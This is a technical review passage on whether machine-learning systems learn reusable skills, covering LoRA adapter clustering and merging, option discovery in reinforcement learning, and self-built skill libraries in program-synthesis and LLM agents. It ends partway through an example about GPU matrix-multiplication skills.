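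However, a shared column does not prove that a skill performs one operation. In our example, the sum task uses the first skill at full strength, but the product task averages two skills, so each has half strength. The first skill may therefore have different effects in the two tasks.

Learned skills are also hard to use on a task that has no row in the table. When Ostapenko and colleagues averaged Polytropon's skills and tested them on the ten new tasks for Phi-2, they scored 65.7%, hardly better than a single adapter's 65.5%. The skills helped more when the system could learn how to combine them. In a second test, with a tenth of the training data, Polytropon scored 61.7 and the single adapter 56.4.

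*Customizable Combination of Parameter-Efficient Modules for Multi-Task Learning* (2023) adds task-specific skills so that the shared skills can be used mainly for what the tasks have in common. This improved performance, but with too many task-specific weights the model became worse at recognising similarities between tasks, as we would expect from the race between pathways.

### Why similar weights can mislead

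Ostapenko and colleagues' experiment shows that similar weights help to predict which tasks benefit from joint training. It doesn't show that the tasks in each cluster need the same procedure, and the weights could be a poor guide to the procedure for several reasons.

Adapters with different weights can have exactly the same effect. Suppose an adapter of rank 1 has A = (0, 1) and B = (2, 0), so it doubles the second input and adds the result to the first output. Reversing the sign of every weight gives A = (0, −1) and B = (−2, 0), but the adapter does the same thing because the two minus signs cancel. The cosine between the two lists of weights is nevertheless −1, the lowest possible value. Starting every adapter from the same initial weights makes such mismatches less likely, but it can also make adapters look similar merely because of that shared start.

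Adapters with similar weights can also behave differently. Suppose two adapters each have 100 weights of equal magnitude and differ only in the sign of one weight. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but if that weight determines whether the model adds or subtracts two numbers, the adapters will give different answers.

A more basic difficulty is that an adapter contains only the changes to a model. If the base model can already add, an adapter for sums in digits and another for questions about months might both use its adder. One adapter would mainly help the model read digits and the other month names, so their weights could have little in common. Conversely, adapters for a history quiz and a chemistry quiz might be very similar because both taught the model to answer with a single letter. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) make the related argument in *Position* that models gain most of their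 knowledge in pretraining, while fine-tuning on instructions mainly teaches the style or format of answers.

To check whether two tasks in a cluster use the same procedure, researchers would have to examine the base model and the adapters together. They could use the kind of transfer that Feucht and colleagues performed between sums and months.

### Recycling public adapters

Users have uploaded many adapters to public websites, and combining the right ones might make new training unnecessary for a new task. *SCALE-LoRA* (2026) explains that most methods focus on which adapters to retrieve and how much weight to give each one. Some methods now make these choices for every input rather than once for a whole task.

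Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, using 958 public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and 100 examples of each of 62 tasks. Their method ranked the adapters by accuracy on these examples, took the best 30, and used the same examples to learn how strongly to apply each one in each part of the model. They also tried training a new adapter on the examples instead.

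| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 46.7% |
| New adapter for the task | 65.7% |
| 30 public adapters | 65.2% |
| New adapter and public adapters (30 in all) | 67.5% |
| New adapter and adapters with random weights (30 in all) | 67.2% |

The benefit of the public adapters looked smaller once Liu and colleagues compared them with a new adapter. Adding public adapters to the new one improved results further, but adding adapters full of random numbers improved them nearly as much. When the new adapter was included, public adapters chosen at random also did about as well as those with similar weights or high scores on the task. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra adapters mostly act as regularisation, reducing overfitting to the 100 examples. This explanation is incomplete, because standard regularisation methods such as weight decay did not help as much.

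The results improved when the researchers replaced the public adapters with ones they had trained themselves on the other 61 tasks. These did better than random weights, but the advantage came from the few most relevant adapters. Without the 20 best adapters for each task, the results were almost the same as with random weights. Adapters can therefore help with a new task, but apparently only if someone has already trained one on a very similar task. This also helps explain why earlier studies, which mostly used adapters trained on carefully selected tasks, got better results.

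### Combining two adapters in sequence

Most of these methods add or average the effects of adapters, but many tasks need the output of one step to become the input of the next. Chen and colleagues used invented facts to test whether combined adapters could handle such a task. One adapter learned who was married to whom, and another learned where each spouse lived. The combined model had to answer where a person's spouse lived. Accuracy stayed below 10% whether the researchers averaged the adapters or routed between them with Arrow, even when they prompted the model to reason step by step.

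Their proposed explanation uses a simplified one-layer transformer. Each adapter changes the output for its own kind of question. A question about where Ann's spouse lives partly resembles both kinds, so both adapters respond at the same time. The output mixes two answers because nothing passes the spouse's name from the first adapter to the second. Real models have many layers, so the proof does not apply to them directly.

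The combination worked much better when each adapter was also trained on examples of the whole process. Chen and colleagues added practice questions about fictional people, with both steps written out in the answers. Accuracy on the original questions then rose to between 74% and 95% in six models. When the practice answers omitted the steps, accuracy was 12% or below. When only one of the two adapters was trained on the practice examples, accuracy never exceeded 36%.

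Combining adapters gave mixed results on mathematics problems. The researchers trained one adapter on simple word problems and another on problems with an extra condition, then tested the pair on problems with two extra conditions. Averaging the adapters raised a small general model's score from 5% to 10%, but lowered the score of a larger model that specialised in mathematics from 68% to 34%. With Arrow, the larger model scored 27%. The larger model had learned to solve problems using code, whereas the adapters had learned from solutions in ordinary language, so they may have suppressed the model's better method.

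In a final variation on the questions about spouses, no practice example combined the two relations used in the test. For example, one adapter had examples about where a person's spouse had studied, and the other had examples of a different pair of relations that ended with a place of residence. Accuracy was still 43% in the smallest model and between 82% and 92% in the other five. Evidently, the adapters could supply the separate facts but had lacked examples of using one answer to look up the next.

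## Do reinforcement-learning agents discover skills that they can reuse?

Reinforcement-learning agents can discover skills that work in new tasks, at least in games and small simulated worlds, but they have trouble doing so from a task's reward alone. The more successful methods add something else, such as a reward for reaching distant places or a limit on how much information each choice of skill can carry. Few experiments test whether similar skills merge into one.

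Skills are easier to use in sequence in reinforcement learning than adapters were, which had difficulty using one answer to look up the next. The environment helps connect an agent's skills, because a skill that ends at a door leaves the agent where the next skill can begin.

### What a skill saves

A reinforcement-learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to learn the policy that earns the most reward over time.

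An option is a skill with its own policy, a set of states where it can start, and a probability of stopping in each state. A higher-level policy chooses an option, which controls the agent's actions until the option stops. The higher-level policy then chooses again.

Suppose a grid has four rooms arranged in a square. Each room is five cells by five, the walls are one cell thick, and each of the four shared walls has a doorway in the middle. An agent in the top left corner has to reach the bottom right corner. The shortest route takes 20 moves: seven to the first doorway, six to the second and seven to the goal.

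If the agent also has an option for walking to each doorway, it can call two of these and then make the last seven moves itself, so it makes nine decisions instead of 20. This also makes the search easier, because the agent has to search 16 possible sequences of two doorway options instead of about 67 million possible sequences of 13 moves.

A doorway option is reusable because it can start from any of the 25 cells in a room and helps with any goal on the other side of the door. Replaying a recording of the first seven moves would reach the doorway from only one cell. *Attention Option-Critic* (2022) points out that many discovery methods assume every option can start anywhere, which makes an option available in every state but not necessarily useful there.

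Options can also hinder an agent. If the goal is in the agent's own room, for example, the doorway options only add wrong choices. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) write in their review of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, that it is still unclear what makes a good set of skills or which problems skills help with.

### Learning options from the task reward

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) introduced a way to learn options from the task's reward, without separate subgoals. The designer chooses the number of options. Training adjusts each option's policy and stopping probabilities to increase the expected reward, while the agent learns when to choose each option.

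Whether an option becomes more likely to stop in state s depends on its advantage,

A(s, ω) = Q(s, ω) − V(s).

Q is the reward the agent expects if it continues with option ω, and V is the reward it expects if it chooses again. When A is negative, training raises the probability of stopping.

The rule for learning when to stop an option can make options collapse to a single step. It compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again. If the agent always picks the best option, continuing is never worth more than choosing again, so the rule never makes options last longer. If continuing is worth 9.9 and the best option is worth 10, training makes stopping more likely, even though the difference is tiny and may just be an estimation error. An agent with one-step options has to make a decision at every move, as it would without options.

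In the other kind of collapse, one option does everything. Each option has a complete policy, so any of them could in principle solve the whole task. If one is slightly better early in training, the agent uses it more, so that option learns faster, much like an overused expert in a mixture-of-experts model.

One remedy is a deliberation cost, which penalises the agent for switching options. With a penalty of 0.5, the comparison above becomes 9.9 − 10 + 0.5 = 0.4, so training now favours continuing. But if the penalty is too high, the agent may never switch, and one option again controls all its behaviour. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) trained the option-critic with a deliberation cost on tasks with continuous actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes later work on the trade-off between long options, which are efficient, and short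 ones, which are more flexible.

The original option-critic showed some transfer. When the researchers moved the goal partway through training in a four-room grid like the one above, the agent with options recovered faster than agents that learned only single moves. This suggests that something the agent had learned was still useful, but not that each option had become a distinct skill.

### The same problem in language-model agents

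Duration is also a problem for agents built from language models. In *HiPER* (2026), the model writes a subgoal, such as heating an object, and then decides at each turn whether to keep it or replace it. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that by the end of training, on more than half of all turns, HiPER was replacing a subgoal it had kept for only one turn. It also sometimes kept a subgoal for too long.

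STAC slightly penalizes the decision to switch subgoals after only one turn and the decision to keep a subgoal for too long. The table gives success rates for a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on text-based household tasks (ALFWorld) and in a simulated online shop (WebShop).

| Method | Subgoals | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No | 37.5% | 44.7% |
| GiGPO | No | 59.1% | 51.3% |
| HiPER | Yes | 83.3% | 61.4% |
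| STAC | Yes | 91.4% | 69.3% |

With STAC, the share of turns on which the model replaced a one-turn subgoal fell from 55% to 7% on ALFWorld and from 60% to 15% on WebShop. Subgoals lasted an average of about four turns on ALFWorld and three on WebShop.

The gain over HiPER is uncertain because each method had only three training runs. By the end of one HiPER run, almost none of the model's output still followed the required format, so part of the gain may come from more reliable formatting. HiPER also beat GiGPO by 24 points on ALFWorld even though most of its subgoals were brief, which suggests that writing a subgoal helps even when it does not last. These results do not show reuse, because Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues measured how long subgoals lasted, not whether the model carried out the same subgoal in the same way in different tasks.

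### Rewarding skills for being different

An agent can also practise skills before it has a task. "Diversity Is All You Need", a 2018 paper usually known as DIAYN, gives the agent a random skill label z and rewards it for reaching states that reveal the label. The main part of its objective is the mutual information between states and skills,

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S).

H(Z) is the uncertainty about which skill the agent is using, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the state. The full objective is

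I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S).

The second term favours varied actions. The third discourages skills that differ only in their actions and lead to the same states. In practice, a second network guesses the skill from the state, and the agent receives the reward

log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q is the probability that the network gives to the true skill and p is the probability of choosing that skill in the first place.

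With four equally likely skills, p is 1/4. If the network always guesses correctly, the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits, the maximum. Four skills that each take the agent to a different room can earn this reward. But so can four skills that take it to four neighbouring cells in one room and keep it there, because the network can distinguish those cells perfectly. The information term rewards both sets equally, even though the second would be almost useless for reaching a distant goal.

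*METRA* (2023) brings distance into the objective. It learns a map φ from states to points, in which states one step apart can be at most one unit apart. Each skill z is a direction on this map, and the reward for a step from s to s′ is

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

If z has length 1, a skill that crosses the four-room grid can earn a reward of up to 20, whereas one that moves to a neighbouring cell and stops can earn at most 1. The objective therefore favours skills that travel far, but these aren't useful for every task. A robot that has to open a jar gains little from being able to run in many directions.

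*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) uses a similar reward in an agent called Wayfarer. Wayfarer learns a Laplacian representation, which is a set of features that change slowly as the agent moves. In the four-room grid, for example, a feature might be low in the two left rooms, high in the two right rooms, and change mainly near the doorways between them. For each feature, Wayfarer learns one option that increases it and another that decreases it. In this example, the first option would take the agent through a doorway to the right, and the second would take it through a doorway to the left.

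A feature might also change slowly for reasons beyond the agent's control, such as a timer counting down. Wayfarer therefore trains its representation to predict which actions the agent took, which favours features the agent can affect. It gives every option the same fixed probability of stopping at each step, so it doesn't have to learn when to stop. If that probability were 0.1, options would last ten steps on average.

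Lintunen and Machado report the best results so far on ten difficult Atari games for agents that learn from a single stream of experience. The largest gains were in games that require long exploration, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. They also report that options discovered in one part of a game worked in parts the agent had not seen. This is stronger evidence of reuse than a high score, but it only shows reuse within the same game.

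### Skills that compress past behaviour

Compression-based methods search recordings of agents' past behaviour for skills. They apply the description-length argument for shared procedures to this behaviour instead of to weights.

Recording the 20 moves in the four-room example takes 40 bits, because identifying one of four moves takes two bits. If the vocabulary also includes the four doorway options, each choice takes three bits, but the trip needs only nine choices, or 27 bits. The options must also be described. If describing all four took 130 bits, the 13 bits saved on each trip would offset that after ten such trips.

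*Learning Options via Compression* (2022) divides the total description length into the length of the message and the length of the model. It directly minimises only the message length, and relies on the general tendency of deep networks to find simple solutions to keep the model small. That weakens the pressure to merge duplicate options. Suppose an agent has two copies of the same doorway option. If it chose between them at random, recording each choice would take an extra bit. But if it always used one copy in the first task and the other in the second, a code that took account of the task would need no extra bits, so merging the copies would shorten only the model.

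*Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) uses a similar objective to merge short segments of behaviour into longer skills. It also limits the number of skills and, after training, keeps only those the agent uses often. The limit makes similar behaviours more likely to share a skill, although a rare but important skill could disappear.

The benefit of compression depends on the environment. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) used skills from *Learning Options via Compression* in four environments and measured how much experience an agent needed to reach a certain level of reward. It also scored how hard each environment is to compress.

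| Environment | Experience needed with skills, as a fraction of that needed without | Incompressibility |
|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking | 0.000007 | 0.00 |
| CompILE2 | 0.00023 | 0.15 |
| Sliding-tile puzzle | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 2×2×2 Rubik's cube | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Skills reduced the experience needed by a factor of more than 4,000 in CompILE2, but by only about a quarter for the cube. The smaller reduction would make sense if solutions to the cube contain few sequences that recur often enough to be worth storing. The averages may overstate the benefit of skills, however, because the researchers recorded a ratio of 1 whenever skills did not help, even if they slowed learning.

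### Finding skills inside a trained sequence model

In these methods, the agent has to build its skills. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google asked whether a network that has learned to predict behaviour already contains skills. They trained small models from scratch to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents. The recordings contained no rewards or labels for the agents' goals.

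In one environment, an agent visited coloured cells on a 7×7 grid in a set order. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", did the same by controlling its eight joints. The new tasks required longer sequences of subgoals in unfamiliar orders. For example, each grid recording had three subgoals, each a pair of colours. The new grid task had six subgoals, and none of the five transitions between them appeared in the recordings.

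The researchers first used labels to check that the models contained usable skills. They froze a model and trained a small controller for each subgoal, a matrix U that changes the model's internal state e to

e + Ue.

When the researchers switched these controllers on in the right order, the model completed the new tasks at a high rate without any change to its own weights. Controllers near the middle of the network worked best. These results come close to level 4 evidence because the researchers chose which controller was active, so they knew which part was directing the behaviour, and because the controllers worked in sequences that were not used to train them.

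A second network, the metacontroller, then had to find the skills without labels. At each step it proposes a code z̃ for a controller, and a switch β between 0 and 1 determines how much of the proposal to accept:

zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁.

The current skill continues when β is 0, and a new one replaces it when β is 1. During training, the part that proposes codes receives the whole recording, including future steps, because an agent's first few steps may not reveal where it is going. The loss combines the error in predicting actions with a penalty on the information that the codes carry, which makes this a form of compression. Kobayashi and colleagues gave the metacontroller no information about when subgoals changed and did not directly penalise switching, but the switch learned to stay near 0 and jump to 1 almost exactly when the subgoal changed.

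For the new tasks, the researchers replaced the part that saw the future with a policy that chose codes using only past information. They trained only this policy by reinforcement learning. It chose a new code only when the switch allowed it, so on the grid it could make about six choices instead of up to 100 moves. The agent received a reward only if it completed the entire sequence.

This method, called internal RL, reached a high success rate. All the alternatives failed to learn within a million episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning started from the same pretrained model, but choosing actions one at a time succeeded only about once in a million attempts, so the agent had almost nothing to learn from. CompILE, an earlier method for finding skills in recordings, also had a success rate that stayed close to zero.

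Two of the other failures resemble the ways the option-critic collapses. When the researchers forced the metacontroller to switch at every step, the agent succeeded fairly often at first but did not improve, presumably because it could not tell which of its many choices had led to the reward. When they trained the metacontroller and the base model together instead of freezing the base model, the metacontroller usually switched once, at the start, and used a single code for everything. Predicting actions first and searching for skills afterwards apparently avoided both problems.

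### How strong is this evidence?

The most direct tests of reuse gave more modest results. Kobayashi and colleagues collected codes that had led the ant to a particular colour and activated them partway through runs in new layouts. The ant then reached the intended colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. When the ant had to go from one colour to another in an order it had never seen in training, the appropriate code raised its success rate from 10% to 24%. The codes clearly had the intended effect, but most attempts still failed. The codes came from random trials, and reinforcement learning can select better ones.

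The success rates for internal RL are also relative to those of the experts. The expert ant completed only 70% of the new tasks, so a score of 100% would mean an actual success rate of 70%. In the ant environment, the metacontroller also learned from cleaner recordings than the base model had, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not get that extra training. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap between internal RL and ordinary reinforcement learning, because the ordinary method so rarely found any reward.

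A larger limitation is that the experts' behaviour divided neatly into subgoals, and the new tasks used the same subgoals. Human writing or everyday behaviour may not divide so cleanly. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution because the setting was controlled, and they leave larger models and tasks to future work. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists an independent implementation from late December 2025 but gives no results.

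### Do similar skills merge?

DIAYN discourages duplicate skills but doesn't merge them. If two of four skills lead to the same states, the network can at best give each a probability of ½, so each gets a reward of log₂ ½ − log₂ ¼ = 1 bit instead of 2. The agent can increase its reward by making one of them lead to states that the other skills don't reach.

Other methods search directly for skills that tasks can share. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searches recordings from several tasks for one set of options that could have produced them all. Each task has its own higher-level policy for using these options. The options receive a simplified version of the state, which leaves out some of the detail that would tie them to a single task. The researchers choose the number of options and the tasks have to share them, so the consolidation is built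 into the method.

In the work from Google, the same code could lead the ant to a colour at different points in a sequence, so the model did not need a new skill for each position. However, the experiments do not show whether "go to blue" and "go to red" use a single navigation procedure inside the frozen model, with the code supplying only the colour, or separate procedures. The controllers would work in either case.

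Wayfarer has a fixed number of options, so it does not accumulate skills, but its training copies useful behaviour from the options to the main network. When an option leads to a reward, the main network also learns from the individual actions the option took. Lintunen and Machado observe that the agent tends to use options in unfamiliar places and single actions once it knows an area well. The option helps the agent find a route, and the main network then learns to follow that route without the option.

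## Do systems that write their own skill libraries reuse what they store?

Systems that write their own skill libraries often fail to reuse what they store. In two language-model systems that solve mathematics problems, almost no stored lemma or function helped with a second problem. Several libraries from 2026 have improved results on new tasks, but it is often unclear how much of the improvement comes from reuse.

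These systems store procedures as text, usually programs, proofs or written advice. That makes reuse easier to measure than in a neural network, because researchers can count the solutions that contain a stored procedure.

### How DreamCoder and Stitch find shared functions

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns to write short programs for tasks such as processing lists. Each task consists of example inputs and outputs. The system repeats three steps:

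1. Solve: search for a program that fits each task, with a neural network suggesting which pieces to try first.
2. Refactor: look for pieces that the successful programs have in common, and add the useful ones to a library as new functions.
3. Train: train the network on the solved tasks and on random programs built from the library, so that it learns when each function is likely to help.

Suppose DreamCoder has written one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts 1 from every number:

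double(l) = if empty(l) then nil else cons(first(l) + first(l), double(rest(l)))

decrement(l) = if empty(l) then nil else cons(first(l) − 1, decrement(rest(l)))

Here nil is the empty list, and cons puts an item at the front of a list. Both programs change the first number and then call themselves on the rest of the list. They differ only in how they change a number, so a single function can do the common work if it receives that change, h, as an input:

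map(h, l) = if empty(l) then nil else cons(h(first(l)), map(h, rest(l)))

double(l) = map(x → x + x, l)

decrement(l) = map(x → x − 1, l)

We can check whether this is worthwhile by counting the symbols to the right of each equals sign, treating "if … then … else" as one symbol and ignoring brackets, commas and arrows. The original programs have 13 and 12 symbols, for a total of 25. The new versions have six each and map has 12, for a total of 24. If a third program squared every number, the totals would be 38 without map and 30 with it. DreamCoder measures length using probabilities rather than symbols, but it makes the same trade-off. This is the description-length argument for sharing, applied to code.

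The map function is hard to find because the doubling program contains first(l) + first(l), which doesn't look like a function applied to first(l). DreamCoder has to rewrite it as "x → x + x, applied to first(l)" before it can find the match. The number of possible rewrites grows exponentially with the length of a program, which makes refactoring slow.

Stitch, which Matthew Bowers and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds candidate functions from the top down instead. It starts with a blank template that matches every expression and fills it in piece by piece. An early template might be "if empty(l) then nil else …", which matches both list programs. Stitch calculates the most that any completed version of a template could save, and drops the template if a function it has already found saves more. Bowers and colleagues reported that Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's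 refactoring.

In both systems, a function normally enters the library only if several existing solutions can use it. Language-model systems usually skip this check. They prompt a model to write a helper function or lemma that might be useful later, store it, and retrieve it when a similar problem appears.

### Counting reuse in LEGO-Prover and TroVE

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, counted how often two such systems used what they had stored. One of them, LEGO-Prover, turns proofs written in English into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can check. Its prover component breaks a proof into steps, requests lemmas (small intermediate theorems) that might help, and retrieves similar ones from the library. Its evolver tries to prove the requested lemmas and to make stored lemmas more useful.

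TroVE writes Python programs to answer mathematics questions. For each question, it generates five programs without using its library, five that create a new function for the library, and five that import an existing function. It then chooses an answer by majority vote.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues distinguished verbatim use, where a whole lemma appears word for word in a solution, from name use, where only its name has to appear. Name use allows for small changes, such as different spacing or comments. A lemma counts as reused only if it appears in the solutions to at least two problems.

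LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but its prover received only 1,233 of them in successful attempts. The prover reused one of these verbatim and six by name, and none more than once. TroVE's final libraries contained only 15 functions. It reused a test for perfect squares in one correct solution and a test for prime numbers in two, for a total of three reuses in 3,201 questions.

LEGO-Prover and TroVE had nevertheless both reported higher accuracy than methods without a library. To find out why, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each theorem in LEGO-Prover its own database, so that no lemma could pass from one problem to another, and the system solved only one fewer problem. They also stopped TroVE from importing functions but still let it generate 15 programs per question. Its accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, including number theory, where it went from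 25.8% to 29.0%.

They suggest that TroVE benefits from voting over many attempts, and that LEGO-Prover benefits from retrying failed lemmas. The evidence about TroVE is stronger, because the LEGO-Prover experiment used only 12 problems, which left few opportunities for work on one problem to help with another.

### Adapted lemmas and equal computation

A stored lemma could also help as an example to adapt, as LEGO-Prover's designers suggested. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) measured this "soft use". They counted the fewest words of a lemma that must be deleted or replaced for the rest to appear in the proof in the same order, even with other text in between. If five words of a 20-word lemma have to change, three quarters of its words appear in the proof.

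By this measure, LEGO-Prover did adapt its lemmas. The ones it retrieved survived in its proofs more often than other lemmas the same model wrote for the same set of problems. But this difference disappeared when the researchers counted only lemmas that survived in the proofs of two problems. LEGO-Prover apparently wrote lemmas too specific to help with more than one problem.

Direct reuse was again almost absent. When LEGO-Prover ran on GPT-4o-mini, the name of a retrieved lemma appeared in 47 of 189 successful proofs, but only one lemma's name appeared in two proofs. Even that reuse was in a faulty step that LEGO-Prover's error-correction rules replaced.

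The researchers then compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, which prompts a model to turn an English proof into a formal one. Each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as a Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt, or 14 times as much with the reasoning model o3-mini, largely because the evolver runs alongside the prover. The table shows the average share of problems solved over three runs.

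| Model | Share of test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini | 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With GPT-4o and o3-mini, LEGO-Prover seems better when both methods get the same number of attempts, but its lead disappears when they get the same budget. The exact differences are uncertain because these samples are smaller. The GPT-4o comparison used a tenth of the test set, or 24 problems, and LEGO-Prover led by one problem.

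A library might need time to become useful, so the researchers also extended the Draft-Sketch-Prove runs to match LEGO-Prover's full cost. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Draft-Sketch-Prove did about as well or better throughout. The researchers could not afford the same comparison with o3-mini.

These audits cover two systems and models that are now old, so they do not show that language models cannot build reusable libraries. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that TroVE's questions offered little to reuse, because they are too varied and Python's standard libraries already contain most of the steps the questions share. In their later paper, they point out that language models can do well with libraries that people have written, so the main difficulty may be writing general procedures rather than using them.

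### Generalising before storing

*VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that makes procedures more general before storing them. The system writes programs and proves them correct in Lean, another formal language. One of its solutions contained a function that inserts a number into a list sorted by last digit. VeriBase replaced "last digit" with a parameter, so the new function works on lists sorted by any chosen property.

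VeriBase also has to generalise the theorems about each function. In this example, it had proved that insertion by last digit keeps all the original items and adds only the new one. It restated this theorem for any sorting property, and Lean checked the new proof. VeriBase then compares each function and its theorems with the library, and adds them, skips them or merges them with existing entries.

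Zhang and colleagues built a general library from 4,191 programs from outside their test benchmarks. On three benchmarks, the library raised the average success rate from 63.0% to 73.0% and reduced the average time to complete a task by 13.2%. Because the system also finished sooner, extra computation during the tests is unlikely to explain the improvement, although building the library also required computation.

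This is much better evidence of useful storage than LEGO-Prover provided, because the library helped with tasks that had not contributed to it. But we cannot tell from the success rate alone how often VeriBase used each theorem, because a library of 3,239 theorems could help with many tasks even if each theorem were useful only once.

### Merging skills that look alike

Many agents built from language models now store "skills", which may be written instructions or short programs. An agent that adds a skill after every task soon collects near-duplicates, which make the right skill harder to find. Developers have tried to consolidate skills by comparing their text or testing what they do.

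*SkillComposer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares skills by their text. Each skill has a name, a description of when to use it, and a set of instructions. The system measures how similar two skills are in each part and averages the three results. If the average is above 0.8, a language model rewrites the pair as a single, more general skill. For example, two skills with similarities of 0.95 for their names, 0.90 for their descriptions and 0.70 for their instructions average 0.85, so the system would merge them even though their instructions, which matter most, are the least alike.

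The researchers trained a small language model to write, merge and improve skills. For merging, they used only training examples in which the merged skill raised success on the two original tasks by at least 40 percentage points on average. The system does not repeat this check when it builds a new library.

In one experiment, merging raised the score on simulated customer-service tasks from 73.8 to 77.5 and on programming problems from 58.5 to 59.0. But the paper's main results list 81.0 and 54.7 for what appears to be the same kind of merged library, compared with 79.5 and 56.6 for the same model with no skills. By those figures, the library helped slightly with customer service but hurt programming performance, so the value of merging remains uncertain.

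SkillComposer did better when it wrote a skill for the current task and refined it over repeated attempts, scoring 84.8 and 59.1. This approach also solved more programming problems in five rounds than five independent attempts did (73.7% compared with 69.7%), although writing the skills took extra computation. In these tests, the skill came from earlier attempts at the same problem, so it could help with that problem without being useful for others.

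### Merging skills that do the same thing

*SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether skills behave alike. The agent operates websites, and its skills are programs with parameters, such as one that filters search results by a chosen price. The system creates a skill only if at least two successful runs support it, and the skill must also work on a held-out example. Skills can call one another.

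To score a library, the system adds the length of all its skills to the length of the shortest descriptions of past successful runs that use those skills. It then looks for changes that reduce the total:

- It merges two skills if they produce the same result in at least 90% of tests, and keeps the shorter one.
- It refactors skills when three or more contain the same sequence of at least three actions, by moving the sequence into a new skill that they can all call.
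- It prunes skills that no recent successful run has used, unless another skill needs them.

The system accepts a change only if the success rate on a separate set of tasks does not fall.

After five rounds of learning, the library had about 470 skills without compaction and 181 with it. Many of the extra skills were near-copies, such as several versions of a login. At least two tasks called 64% of the skills with compaction (about 116) and about 21% without it (about 99). Compaction therefore raised the reuse rate mainly by shrinking the rest of the library.

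Compaction also raised success rates modestly, from 39.6% to 42.7% on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and from 40.0% to 43.5% on kinds of website excluded from training. The strongest competing method scored 26.3% on the excluded kinds, so most of SCAFFOLD's advantage there came from other parts of the system. On WebArena, removing the step that fine-tunes the model on successful runs lowered the success rate by 8.0 percentage points, and preventing skills from calling one another lowered it by 6.3.

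Every method could take at most 30 basic actions, and a skill that clicked five times used five of them, so longer skills did not let the agent take more actions. He and colleagues also report that SCAFFOLD used fewer tokens per successful task than SkillWeaver, an earlier skill-library system. Of the agent libraries discussed here, SCAFFOLD's has the strongest evidence of reuse, because the researchers counted calls from different tasks and tested the skills on new websites. The skills transferred less well to GitHub, whose pages work differently from those of online shops.

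### Deciding what to keep

Other systems maintain a library after the agent has built it. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) uses fixed rules to merge redundant skills, repair failing ones and retire those that are rarely useful. This maintenance raised the scores of agents that retrieve skills from a library by 0.68 to 2.90 percentage points on simulated household tasks, with almost no additional use of a language model. To create libraries of more than 229 skills, the researchers added deliberately damaged versions of skills, including outdated copies and skills with the wrong interface. Those libraries contained the kinds of defect that SkillOps looks for, so real libraries might benefit less.

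How a system judges usefulness also affects which skills survive. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, give each skill a utility score, u, and update it only after tasks that retrieved the skill:

u ← (1 − α)u + αr.

Here r is the average reward on those tasks, and α determines how quickly the score changes. If u is 0.6, α is 0.2 and the new tasks earn an average reward of 0.1, the score falls to 0.5. A skill that no task retrieves keeps its score, so an important but rarely needed skill can stay in the library. The system removes skills whose scores fall too low, and it checks every proposed version of the library on separate tasks before adopting it.

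### What merging can lose

In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared merging with two alternatives in agents that do machine-learning research. The agents made 100 attempts at each of ten data-science competitions and 50 at each of 50 programming problems for graphics processors (GPUs). After each attempt, they could record lessons as skills for later attempts at the same task.

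In the merging condition, the system combined a new skill with the most similar existing one if their similarity was at least 0.8. In the deletion condition, it removed any skill that the agent had not selected for five attempts in a row. In the promotion condition, it turned some successful skills into permanent rules that appeared in every later prompt.

| Method | Average improvement over an unmanaged library |
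|---|---|
| Merging | 2.2% |
| Promotion | 3.0% |
| Deletion | 4.1% |

Merging skills slowed the library's growth and improved results for all three language models on both benchmarks. Deleting skills helped more on average and left much smaller libraries. With one model, the agent finished each competition with an average of 31 skills, compared with 312 without library management.

Tam and colleagues give an example of how merging can discard useful details. The task was to write a fast GPU program for multiplying matrices, using 32-bit numbers (FP32) throughout. Some GPUs have special circuits, called tensor cores, that multiply matrices quickly but often use less precise numbers. By the tenth attempt, the agent had recorded two similar skills:

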